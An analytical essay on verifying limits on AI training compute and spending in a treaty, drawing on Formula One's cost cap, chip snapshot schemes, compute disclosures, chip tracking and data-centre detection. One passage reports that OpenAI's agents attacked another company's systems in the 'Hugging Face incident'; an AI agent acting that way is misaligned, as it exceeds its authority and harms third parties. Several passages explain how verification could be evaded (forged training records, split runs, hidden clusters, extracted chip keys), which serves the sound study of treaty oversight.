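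Exchange-rate changes can still affect what a team can buy. Suppose a British team plans to spend its full cap of £170.09 million at the preset rate, with 30% of it on purchases priced in dollars. If the pound fell by 10%, those purchases would cost £5.7 million more and put the team 3.3% over the cap. If the pound rose by 10%, the team would save £4.6 million, which it could spend on something else.

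The rules let a team avoid the loss by restating its foreign-currency costs at the preset rate, or at a newer average if the FIA has announced one by 31 October of the previous year. A team that does this must restate all such costs, in every currency, except those the cap already excludes. The table shows the British team's reported spending with and without the adjustment, assuming the FIA has not announced a newer rate.

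| Market rate | Cost of dollar purchases | Reported total, not restated | Reported total, restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.14 per pound | £56.7 million | £175.8 million | £170.1 million |
| $1.26 per pound | £51.0 million | £170.1 million | £170.1 million |
| $1.39 per pound | £46.4 million | £165.5 million | £170.1 million |

The team would restate its costs when the pound is weak and leave them alone when it is strong. Since the adjustment is part of the year's calculation, the team can presumably decide after seeing how the rate moved. The option protects it from losses under the limit and lets it keep gains, although a weak pound still costs it money.

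If the adjustment were compulsory, it would suit an AI spending limit well. In the earlier example of a developer that spends 70% on traded inputs and 30% on local ones, a 25% rise in the dollar reduces what the developer can buy under a limit fixed in local currency by 15%. If the developer had to record its dollar purchases at the old exchange rate, its reported costs would not change and it could buy as much compute as before. This method uses each company's actual purchases, so negotiators would not have to guess the split between dollar and local spending, as they would with a limit set partly in each currency.

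If the adjustment were optional, as it is in Formula One, a 20% fall in the dollar would let the same developer buy 16% more compute, while a rise would not reduce how much it could buy under the limit. A treaty should therefore make the adjustment mandatory. It would also need a rule for chips bought from a local reseller. A Chinese reseller's yuan price will probably follow the dollar, but the invoice contains no foreign currency amount to restate. The method also doesn't correct for the premium that Chinese buyers pay because of export controls, since that is a difference in price rather than in exchange rates.

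### High wages and unequal inflation

Engineers cost more in some countries than in others, and the cap includes an adjustment for this. The FIA calculates a "Consideration Factor" by dividing average wages in a team's country by the weighted average for all the teams' countries, using figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A team may deduct:

deduction = eligible pay − eligible pay / factor

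For example, a team in Switzerland with a factor of 1.25 and eligible pay of $80 million may deduct $16 million, or about 7% of the cap, so only $64 million of that pay counts. A team with a factor of 0.8 gets no deduction, but it does not have to add anything either. The rule helps teams in expensive countries without taking anything away from teams in cheap ones, which probably makes it easier to accept, but it also raises the total that the teams may spend.

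The adjustment resembles the compute PPP described earlier because it treats wages differently from equipment. It would need some changes to work for AI. China is not an OECD member, so the parties would have to find another source of data on its wages. Average wages are also a poor guide to what AI researchers earn. The FIA counts at most $250,000 of each employee's pay towards the adjustment, and only for staff who mainly work and pay tax in the team's home country, so three-quarters of a $1 million salary would get no adjustment. The definition also doesn't specify whether to compare wages at market exchange rates or at PPP, which could matter a good deal for a country as expensive as Switzerland.

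From 2027 the cap rises with inflation. The FIA takes a weighted average of inflation rates in different countries and applies it to every team. If inflation in the year to June is at least 2% higher than the previous calendar year's figure, the FIA uses the June figure.

A common index helps teams in countries with low inflation. For example, if two equally weighted countries had inflation of 5% and 1%, both caps would rise by 3% a year. After five years, the first country's cap would buy about 9% less at home than at the start, while the second's would buy about 10% more. Market exchange rates tend to offset such differences in the long run, but the preset rate does not change.

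An outdated preset currency rate could become a serious problem for a treaty between the United States and China. The yuan's PPP rate fell 15% between 2021 and 2025. Under a rate set in 2021 and a common index, a Chinese developer's limit would have bought about 18% more local inputs by 2025 than an American developer's. A sport can rewrite its rules when this happens. The FIA approved the seventh issue of its 2026 regulations in June, during the season. A treaty would need to update the preset rate automatically every few years, because the country that benefits from an old rate would have little reason to agree to a new one.

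### What the cap leaves out

The FIA's cap excludes drivers' pay and the pay of the three other people who cost the team most. It also excludes marketing, property, interest, income tax, employers' social security contributions, legal and financial administration, and most travel to races. Bonuses are exempt up to $12 million, or $14.5 million for some successful teams, as long as they stay within 20% of fixed pay. Engines are exempt up to a maximum price, and their manufacturers have a separate cap.

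Some of these exclusions make the cap fairer between countries. Rents, payroll taxes and income taxes differ widely from place to place, and paying more of them does not make a team's car faster. An AI limit could exclude them for the same reason. Exempting the best-paid staff would be more dangerous, because a laboratory could then pay a few exceptional researchers any amount, and a spending limit is partly meant to restrain competition for talent.

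The FIA has workable answers to several of the accounting problems that a limit on AI spending would face:

- If a team buys from a related company, it must record the higher of the contract price and the fair market value. Related companies include those with "significant influence" over the team, even if they do not control it. This would cover a cloud company with a large minority stake in an AI developer, which the Californian definition of an affiliate could miss.
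- Barter counts at the same higher value, so a developer could not hide the cost of computing by paying for it with something other than cash.
- If a team has subtracted certain government research incentives from its costs, it must add them back.
- If a team wrote off equipment unusually fast between 2023 and 2025 and uses it from 2026 onwards, the amount counts in the year when it first uses the equipment again.

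The last rule would stop AI companies from writing off their chips just before a treaty came into force. It would not affect chips that had aged normally.

### Red Bull's overspend

Under the 2026 rules, a team that exceeds the cap by less than 2% receives a fine and usually a minor sporting penalty. At 2% or more, it must also lose points in the constructors' championship, and the judges can exclude it from the competition.

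The best-known breach was in 2021, the cap's first year. In October 2022 the FIA announced that Red Bull had exceeded the cap by 1.6%, or a little under £1.9 million. The team accepted a $7 million fine and a 10% reduction in its allowance for aerodynamic testing over the following year. The FIA said the excess would have been 0.37% if Red Bull had treated a tax credit correctly.

The decision came about ten months after the season ended, and Max Verstappen kept the drivers' title he had won with Red Bull. An AI treaty that relied on annual accounts would have the same delay, and the developer might have trained and released its model by the time auditors found a violation. The reduced testing allowance is a more useful idea for a treaty, which could subtract several times the overspend from the violator's limit for the next year. That would hurt a rich company more than a fine would.

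It is easier to punish a racing team than a state. The FIA can demand access to staff emails and devices, and a team's senior managers have to sign its figures. A team that refuses to disclose its accounts can lose its place in the championship, and with it most of its business, whereas a government that leaves an AI treaty keeps its chips and researchers. The teams also benefit from a cap that keeps the sport affordable and the races close, but the United States might see close competition with China in AI as a reason to reject the treaty.

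### A limit on simulation computing

Formula One also limits the computing that teams may use to simulate airflow around a car. This is a small-scale compute limit between competitors, and its unit has already had to change once.

In the mid-2010s the rules measured this computing in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second, which teams calculated from the theoretical peak speed of their processors. Airflow simulations often spend more time waiting for data from memory than doing arithmetic, so a newer processor could have a much higher peak speed without finishing a simulation proportionately faster. Upgrading to such a processor used more of a team's allowance than the gain in simulation speed justified, so teams had a reason to choose processors with a low peak speed that still ran their software well.

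The rules now use "allocation unit hours":

allocation unit hours = processor cores × hours × clock speed in gigahertz

A simulation that runs on 1,000 cores at 3 gigahertz for 100 hours uses 300,000 units. The number of operations a core can perform per clock tick no longer matters, so a core that performs 16 uses up the allowance at the same rate as one that performs eight at the same clock speed, despite having twice the peak speed. The change seems mainly meant to let teams buy modern hardware without a penalty.

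The FIA's switch to a unit based on cores and clock speed also replaced one distortion with another, since teams now have a reason to look for cores that do as much as possible in each clock cycle. As processors improve, the same number of units will allow more simulation. The FIA can tolerate this because it wants to contain costs and keep the competition fair, and it can lower the allowance whenever it likes. This growth would be a bigger problem for a treaty meant to restrict capability. Peak speed has already proved a poor guide to the value of Nvidia's H20, and a unit based on cores and clock speed would be worse for AI chips, whose cores vary enormously in what they can do.

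Formula One gives less successful teams a larger allowance for aerodynamic testing, including simulation. From 2022 to 2025, the previous season's champions received 70% of the standard allowance, and the team that came tenth received 115%. Rivals will apparently accept a handicap for the leader if they all profit from an exciting contest. An equivalent rule for AI would give China a higher limit than the United States, and the US government would almost certainly refuse it.

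### Thresholds in a basket of currencies

The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement requires its members to open large public contracts to one another's companies. It defines "large" in special drawing rights, a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on a basket of dollars, euros, yuan, yen and pounds. For most members, the threshold for central government purchases of goods is 130,000 units. Governments generally convert the thresholds into their own currencies every two years, using an average exchange rate over the previous two years.

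An AI agreement could use a similar average to discourage manipulation, and fixing the converted figure for two years would give companies time to plan. China might also find it easier to sign a limit set in the basket than one set in dollars, particularly as the basket includes the yuan.

The economic advantages of using special drawing rights are smaller than they look. Dollars have made up about 43% of the basket since 2022. If the dollar rose by 25% against the other four currencies, a limit in special drawing rights would fall by about 11% in dollars and rise by about 11% in the others. An American developer, whose costs are all in dollars, could then buy 11% less compute. A foreign developer with 70% of its costs in dollars and 30% in local currency could buy about 6% less, because its local inputs would be cheaper in dollars. Under a plain dollar limit, the American developer could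 buy as much compute as before, and the foreign developer could buy 6% more.

In both cases the foreign developer ends up about 6% ahead of the American one. The basket changes how much compute everyone can buy, even though chip prices in dollars haven't changed, and it doesn't close the gap between the two developers. Averaging only delays the effect. Converting the limit once and requiring every developer to record foreign purchases at the preset rate would leave both with the compute they started with.

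Currency conversion for a procurement threshold can be fairly rough because errors have small consequences. If the converted figure is 10% too high, some contracts just above the intended level stay closed to foreign bidders for two years. With a cap on AI spending, the same error would allow a 10% larger budget, and rivals would have a reason to dispute every conversion.

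## Verifying what declared chips are used for

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) recounts that inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. AI chips give off no such signal, and developers can train forbidden and permitted models on the same hardware, changing only the code and data.

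An agreement on training compute therefore needs another way to check declared compute, meaning the chips and data centres that a party has reported to the inspecting body. Inspectors have to establish:

- how many operations the chips performed
- how many of those operations went into training
- whether runs that a developer reports separately are parts of one larger run

Counting the chips gives an upper bound on the operations they can perform in a given time. At full theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 3×10^26 operations in a year, so a data centre of that size could not exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP by itself within a year. The count is of little use for checking a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because 32 H100s could reach it in a year.

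### Snapshots and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes using the weights in a chip's memory as evidence. During training each chip holds part of the model, and the exact values depend on the data, the settings and the random starting point of that run. The scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the weights to the developer's storage. It also computes a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust.
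2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors receive only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each snapshot, the developer must identify the training run that produced it.
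5. Inspectors rerun a few short segments of that run, from one intermediate version to the next, and check that they get nearly the same weights.
6. If the record is genuine, inspectors can calculate the run's total compute from it and compare the total with the limit.

A developer who refused to take part would come under suspicion, as a company does when it refuses a financial audit.

Inspectors rerun only segments of a training run because repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. They look for nearly identical weights because small hardware variations make exact repetition impossible. Rerunning 1% of a developer's training would take roughly 1% of its training compute, an overhead Shavit thinks developers would accept much more readily than 20%.

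The weakest part of the scheme is the test for forged records. It builds on an earlier test of who owns a model, which other papers had already shown how to fool. A state that breaks a treaty is a harder opponent, since it knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the run itself. Shavit leaves a provably secure test as an open problem. He suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, but this is difficult with reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training material as it goes. Reinforcement learning has become far more important since 2023, so this difficulty now affects many of the runs that would matter most under a treaty.

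To stop developers from reporting one long run as many short ones, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short seed. A run that secretly continued an earlier one would fail this check. Fine-tuning always starts from existing weights, so a treaty would have to make an exception for it and add the earlier run's compute to the total. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way for cloud providers to detect customers who split up their work to avoid regulation. Such detection is less reassuring where the government under inspection owns the cloud provider.

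The scheme also needs chips with suitable security features, which many older ones lack. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no simple way to distinguish this work from AI training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from the snapshots, so the scheme could not verify what those chips were used for.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip with an incriminating snapshot. The number they must check in a year is:

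chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Here p is the chance of detection inspectors want, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds the evidence. In one of Shavit's cases, a developer owns 100,000 H100s and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a training run of 9.9×10^24 FLOP. He assumes the chips work at full speed, so the run needs 314 of them for a year, or 0.314% of the stock. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of taking at least one in a 30-day inspection period. Multiplying 0.314% by 95% gives a q of 0.298%, and the formula then gives a sample of 771 chips a year, or about 63 in each period.

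The same calculation gives about 7,600 chips a year for a limit of 10^24 FLOP and seven for a limit of 10^27. In every case, the odds of detection apply to runs of at least twice the limit. Snapshots taken before a run reaches the limit can't show a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, so a run that only slightly exceeds the limit would almost certainly go undetected.

Several companies could also contribute a few chips each to one forbidden run, so Shavit suggests that an international body treat all the world's chips as a single stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. He assumes that one person can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 in 2021. Lowering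 the limit to 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors. At an assumed $200,000 per inspector, the annual cost would rise from $46 million to $460 million, which is still small compared with the price of the chips.

### Six layers of verification

Shavit's scheme depends heavily on the chip's firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, so that verification could still work if one of them failed.

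| Layer | How it works | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip keeps logs of its activity for confidential analysis | Needs research; states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate total activity and rerun samples of the declared work | Needs research, new sensors and trusted computers |
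| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon; a small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start soon; some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their own methods | Already exists; other states cannot easily check the findings |

If chips have security features, inspectors could rely on attestation, a signed statement of which software a chip has run. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, which a state that owns the chip can try to extract by physically attacking it. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would find. The state being inspected also has to trust the manufacturer. China, for example, would want to know that an American design had no hidden functions, but Baker and colleagues list checking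 a finished chip against its published design among the unsolved problems.

Devices outside the chip avoid some of this because engineers can fit them to existing hardware. A power meter, for instance, can show that a supposedly idle chip is working. It is less useful for a chip declared to be in use, since the inspector must then know how long the declared work should have taken. If a run achieved 40% utilisation and the inspector accepted a claim of 30%, a quarter of the declared chip-hours could have gone to undeclared work. Baker and colleagues call for better methods of predicting utilisation for this kind of accounting.

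A simpler measure, which would not require inspectors to see any code, would restrict the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still serve customers, because text needs only a few bytes per token. But to train one model together, many groups would have to exchange updates to its weights, and a full set of 16-bit updates for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would take over 600 years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only about seven and a half months to reach 10^24, so this measure suits a high limit much better than a low one. It also would not stop the chips from generating samples for another model's reinforcement learning, because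 those samples are text and could be sent over the slow link.

Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they review need years of research. The most promising exception is one version of a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and checks what the chip does. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, still describes the technical tools as not ready to deploy. He is not an expert and used AI heavily in his research, but his conclusion fits the warning from Baker and colleagues that, without substantial further work on the technical layers, states could probably circumvent them. Companies are working on such tools. Free Times'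 *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from Lucid Computing that reports whether a chip is training, and a system from Amodo Design that reruns parts of declared work.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic and says the amount and allocation of compute can be verified now or soon. Its methods include human audits, which need access and some trust. The two views are compatible if a government will let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and Scher and Thiergart likewise expect physical access to make up for much of the missing technology. David thinks that without that access, a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let them reopen under supervision, which would make an agreement considerably cheaper.

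Combining layers raises the chance of detection. If three independent layers each had a 60% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. But if each also had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an innocent state would face at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. The layers may also be less independent than they look, because whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if the few people who know about a violation are loyal and discreet.

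### Compute disclosures

To enforce a limit on the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, inspectors must know what all of a company's chips were doing, not just that a run took place. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs this information, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

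Dean and Larsen describe how such disclosures could work. The company would log every job on its chips with the chip-hours, chip type, time and responsible user. For research, the log would include the code and datasets. For inference, it would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the results were later used in training. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company would estimate how much compute was idle. In the example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle.

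Deciding what counts as capabilities research takes judgment, since a better tool for testing models may also help to improve them. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. That makes the rule harder to exploit, but it could penalise safety research that has other uses.

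The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also briefly describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that group actually went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. Readers would still have to recognise it from the company's description, so an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want the company to publish it where false statements carry legal penalties, such as in its financial reports.

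Auditors who depend on the company for their income may be too lenient. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares commercial AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 crash. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Scholl is writing about safety certification, but a company could shop for a compute auditor in the same way. An international agreement could avoid this problem if the inspecting body chose the auditors and paid them from a common fund.

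### A 15% cap and a 6% error

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors "could limit error to ~6%, even under significant adversarial pressure". In their summary, this could mean either 6% of the reported figure or six percentage points of the company's total compute. The second reading seems more natural because the disclosures divide up total compute. At their proposed cap of 15%, the error would be up to about 0.9 percentage points on the first reading and six on the second.

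| | Error of six percentage points | Error of 6% of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| True share if the audit finds 15% | 9–21% | 14.1–15.9% |
| Audit finding that proves compliance | 9% or less | About 14.1% or less |
| Audit finding that proves a violation | More than 21% | More than about 16% |

With an error of six percentage points, an auditor who found 12% could not certify compliance, and one who found 18% could not prove a violation. The table allows for errors in either direction, but a cheating company would try only to make its share look smaller. If all the error came from hidden work, a finding of 15% would mean a true share between 15% and 21%, so any finding above the 15% limit would prove a violation. Proving compliance would still require a finding of 9% or less.

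The parties would have to decide who bears the uncertainty. If they require a finding of 9% or less, they can be sure that nobody exceeds 15%, but an honest company loses two-fifths of its allowance. If they accept any finding up to 15%, a company might be using as much as 21%. In the earlier example of a company that starts from 66% and quadruples its total compute every year, using 21% instead of 15% would shorten the delay from about 13 months to 10. That seems tolerable for a first voluntary scheme, and probably better than forcing honest companies down to 9%. The argument for the stricter rule is stronger between rival states, since each would assume that the other was using the whole margin.

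For a company with a million H100-equivalents, a margin of six percentage points is 60,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, these could perform about 7.6×10^26 operations in a year, more than the estimated total for training Grok 4. If the error were instead 6% of the reported figure, a finding of 15% would still leave 9,000 chips unaccounted for, enough for about 1.1×10^26 operations in a year.

Accounts with this much error cannot enforce a low limit on individual runs. The 60,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, in about 12 hours. Baker and colleagues restrict their analysis to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, partly because smaller jobs could fall within the margin of error. Yet even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% utilisation would perform about 4×10^24 FLOP, four times that limit. Shavit's snapshots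 are better suited to detecting short, large runs. If the 60,000 chips continued for another 12 hours after passing the limit, nearly 3,000 of them would hold a snapshot with evidence of the violation.

### Keeping secrets during inspections

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that AI inspections involve a trade-off between verification and secrecy, because each extra measure may expose valuable information. Better AI tools increase this risk because inspectors can use them to learn more from the same data. Even power readings that seem harmless when the parties sign an agreement might later reveal something about a model's design. The article compares this to the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake.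 Inspectors could check on site, but they could also spy. The article recounts that the talks failed to produce a full ban and that the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

A training record contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. Shavit proposes giving inspectors hashes at first and revealing the record itself only inside a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have checked and that have no outside connection. The tests run there, and the inspectors learn only whether the developer passed. Developers that don't want foreigners in their data centres could remove the storage from selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order", because each side must be sure the other has not tampered with the hardware.

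Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a given reply. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as generating the reply. Proving every reply would therefore be impractical, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to chip time. An auditor could use these sampled proofs to check that chips listed as serving customers had run the stated model. FlashProve does not cover training,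 and a valid proof does not show that the chips did nothing else. In 2023 Shavit judged cryptographic proofs of large training runs too inefficient to use.

Military work is harder to accommodate. A government is unlikely to put the training record of a weapons system into a shared computer, however secure, but exempting military data centres would give it an obvious place for forbidden runs. One compromise would be to count the chips at military sites, meter their power and restrict the links between them, without looking at code or data. This would give less certainty, so the parties might also have to limit the number of chips at each site.

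Companies have similar worries about outside evaluators. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI want control over what evaluators publish, to protect trade secrets. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of one outside report on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, and removed non-public information. The researchers said the report kept their main conclusions. A treaty could let the inspected party remove technical details from a public report, but the inspecting body would need the full version. The inspected party should have no control over the compute totals or the auditor's verdict.

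Negotiators could at least use Shavit's formula to calculate how far the chance of detection would fall if they agreed to fewer inspections. For 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, halving the 771 annual inspections would lower that chance from 90% to 68%, assuming the snapshots and the tests of training records worked as intended.

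## Finding undeclared chips and undeclared spending

If a country owned a million H100s and declared 990,000 of them, the other 10,000 could perform 10^24 operations in about three days at 40% utilisation, even if inspectors checked every declared chip perfectly. Checks inside declared data centres therefore protect a limit only if the chips elsewhere are too few to break it.

In their July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks:

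- holding declared chips to the rules
- making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared

For each task, they ask how small a forbidden cluster could be before enforcement stopped working. They think the first two tasks would remain manageable even for small clusters, because inspectors can track individual chips. In the worst case, states could cut the power to a declared data centre or halt chip production. The third task gets much harder as clusters shrink, because a small data centre looks like any other building. Yet most of the eight proposals they compare concentrate on the first task.

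The study covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out consumer graphics cards and how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### What hidden chips could do

The table shows how quickly hidden H100s could reach three possible limits, assuming 40% utilisation of their 16-bit peak speed. Training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would halve the times.

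| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. Breaking a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, well above that size. Breaking a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take only 80, so inspectors enforcing the lower limit would have to find clusters a thousand times smaller. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3×10^26 FLOP in a year, so it could not break a limit higher than that within the year.

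That figure would change over time. If the parties started at 10^27 FLOP and cut the limit threefold a year to offset algorithmic progress, the limit would fall below 1.3×10^26 after about two years. Better hardware would also let a site do more computing without becoming easier to detect, because its visibility depends on its power and cooling rather than its computing speed. If new chips performed twice as many operations per watt, a 10 MW site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10^27 FLOP in four years instead of eight.

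A violator could also split the chips between sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might train a model together, so states might have to monitor fairly small data centres. They prefer to track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

### Following new chips from the factory

Chip tracking is feasible because few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins processors to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

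Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. States would normally refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking machines outside the system. A factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. A secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build today. Secret production might become possible if much simpler chips were enough for a violation, but the factory would still be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

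Once a chip is installed, inspectors need to know that it stays there. They can count the chips and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately if governments allowed access. Chips could also report their location. A server with a known position would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign a reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. However, someone who extracted the key could move the chip and reply from another computer.

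Some chips would probably stay outside any such system. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

Smuggling under American export controls gives some idea of how chips escape when tracking is weak. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. Public allegations covered nearly 300,000, but many remain unproven in court. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia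 processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it counted the company's equipment.

Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways. The first method started with reported diversions from legitimate suppliers and adjusted for undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales, giving a median of about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the first method depends on a guess that authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling.

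A treaty should prevent more smuggling than export controls do, because both the exporting and importing governments would have promised to stop the trade. Selling smuggled chips is not illegal in China today. But a government that planned to cheat could help the smugglers, and the seller's own checks may not stop them. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff came to inspect the installation, yet Epoch includes those chips in its tables of smuggling allegations.

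### Accounting for existing chips

Even perfect tracking of new chips would not account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips belong to identifiable companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to unspecified Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

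These are probably H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. The difference matters to inspectors because an Nvidia B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s in Epoch's smuggling data, so 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could be just 4,000 B200s.

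Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns 15.7 million chips by combining company disclosures with analysts' estimates in a statistical model. It does not trace individual chips to their owners or track where they are. Its Chinese total excludes smuggled chips, which are presumably counted under the foreign companies that first bought them. Inspectors could use the estimates to check whether a country's declaration was plausible, but they would still have to count the chips.

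Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place could reach 10^27 FLOP in a month, but they would need about a gigawatt of power, as much as a large power station produces. The unaccounted-for chips are more likely to be scattered among many owners, so the figure is a poor guide to how many any one government could secretly bring together.

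### Looking for data centres from outside

Large data centres are easy to find. Epoch AI identified one in Madison County, Mississippi, by spotting newly cleared land in satellite images and comparing the buildings with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that some of their cooling equipment has to be outdoors, which makes them especially easy to recognise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* located 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the world total at the time. Its database has since grown to 99 sites, including one in Abilene, Texas, with about a million H100-equivalents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

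A violator would build a smaller site. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It therefore has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of that size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

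There is little evidence that satellites can reliably detect the largest of these three sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are far too few to locate the detection threshold precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that a single study cannot establish the smallest detectable size.

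The share of data centres that a classifier recognises also doesn't show how often it raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary buildings, inspectors who used it to search a million such buildings would have 1,000 of them to rule out.

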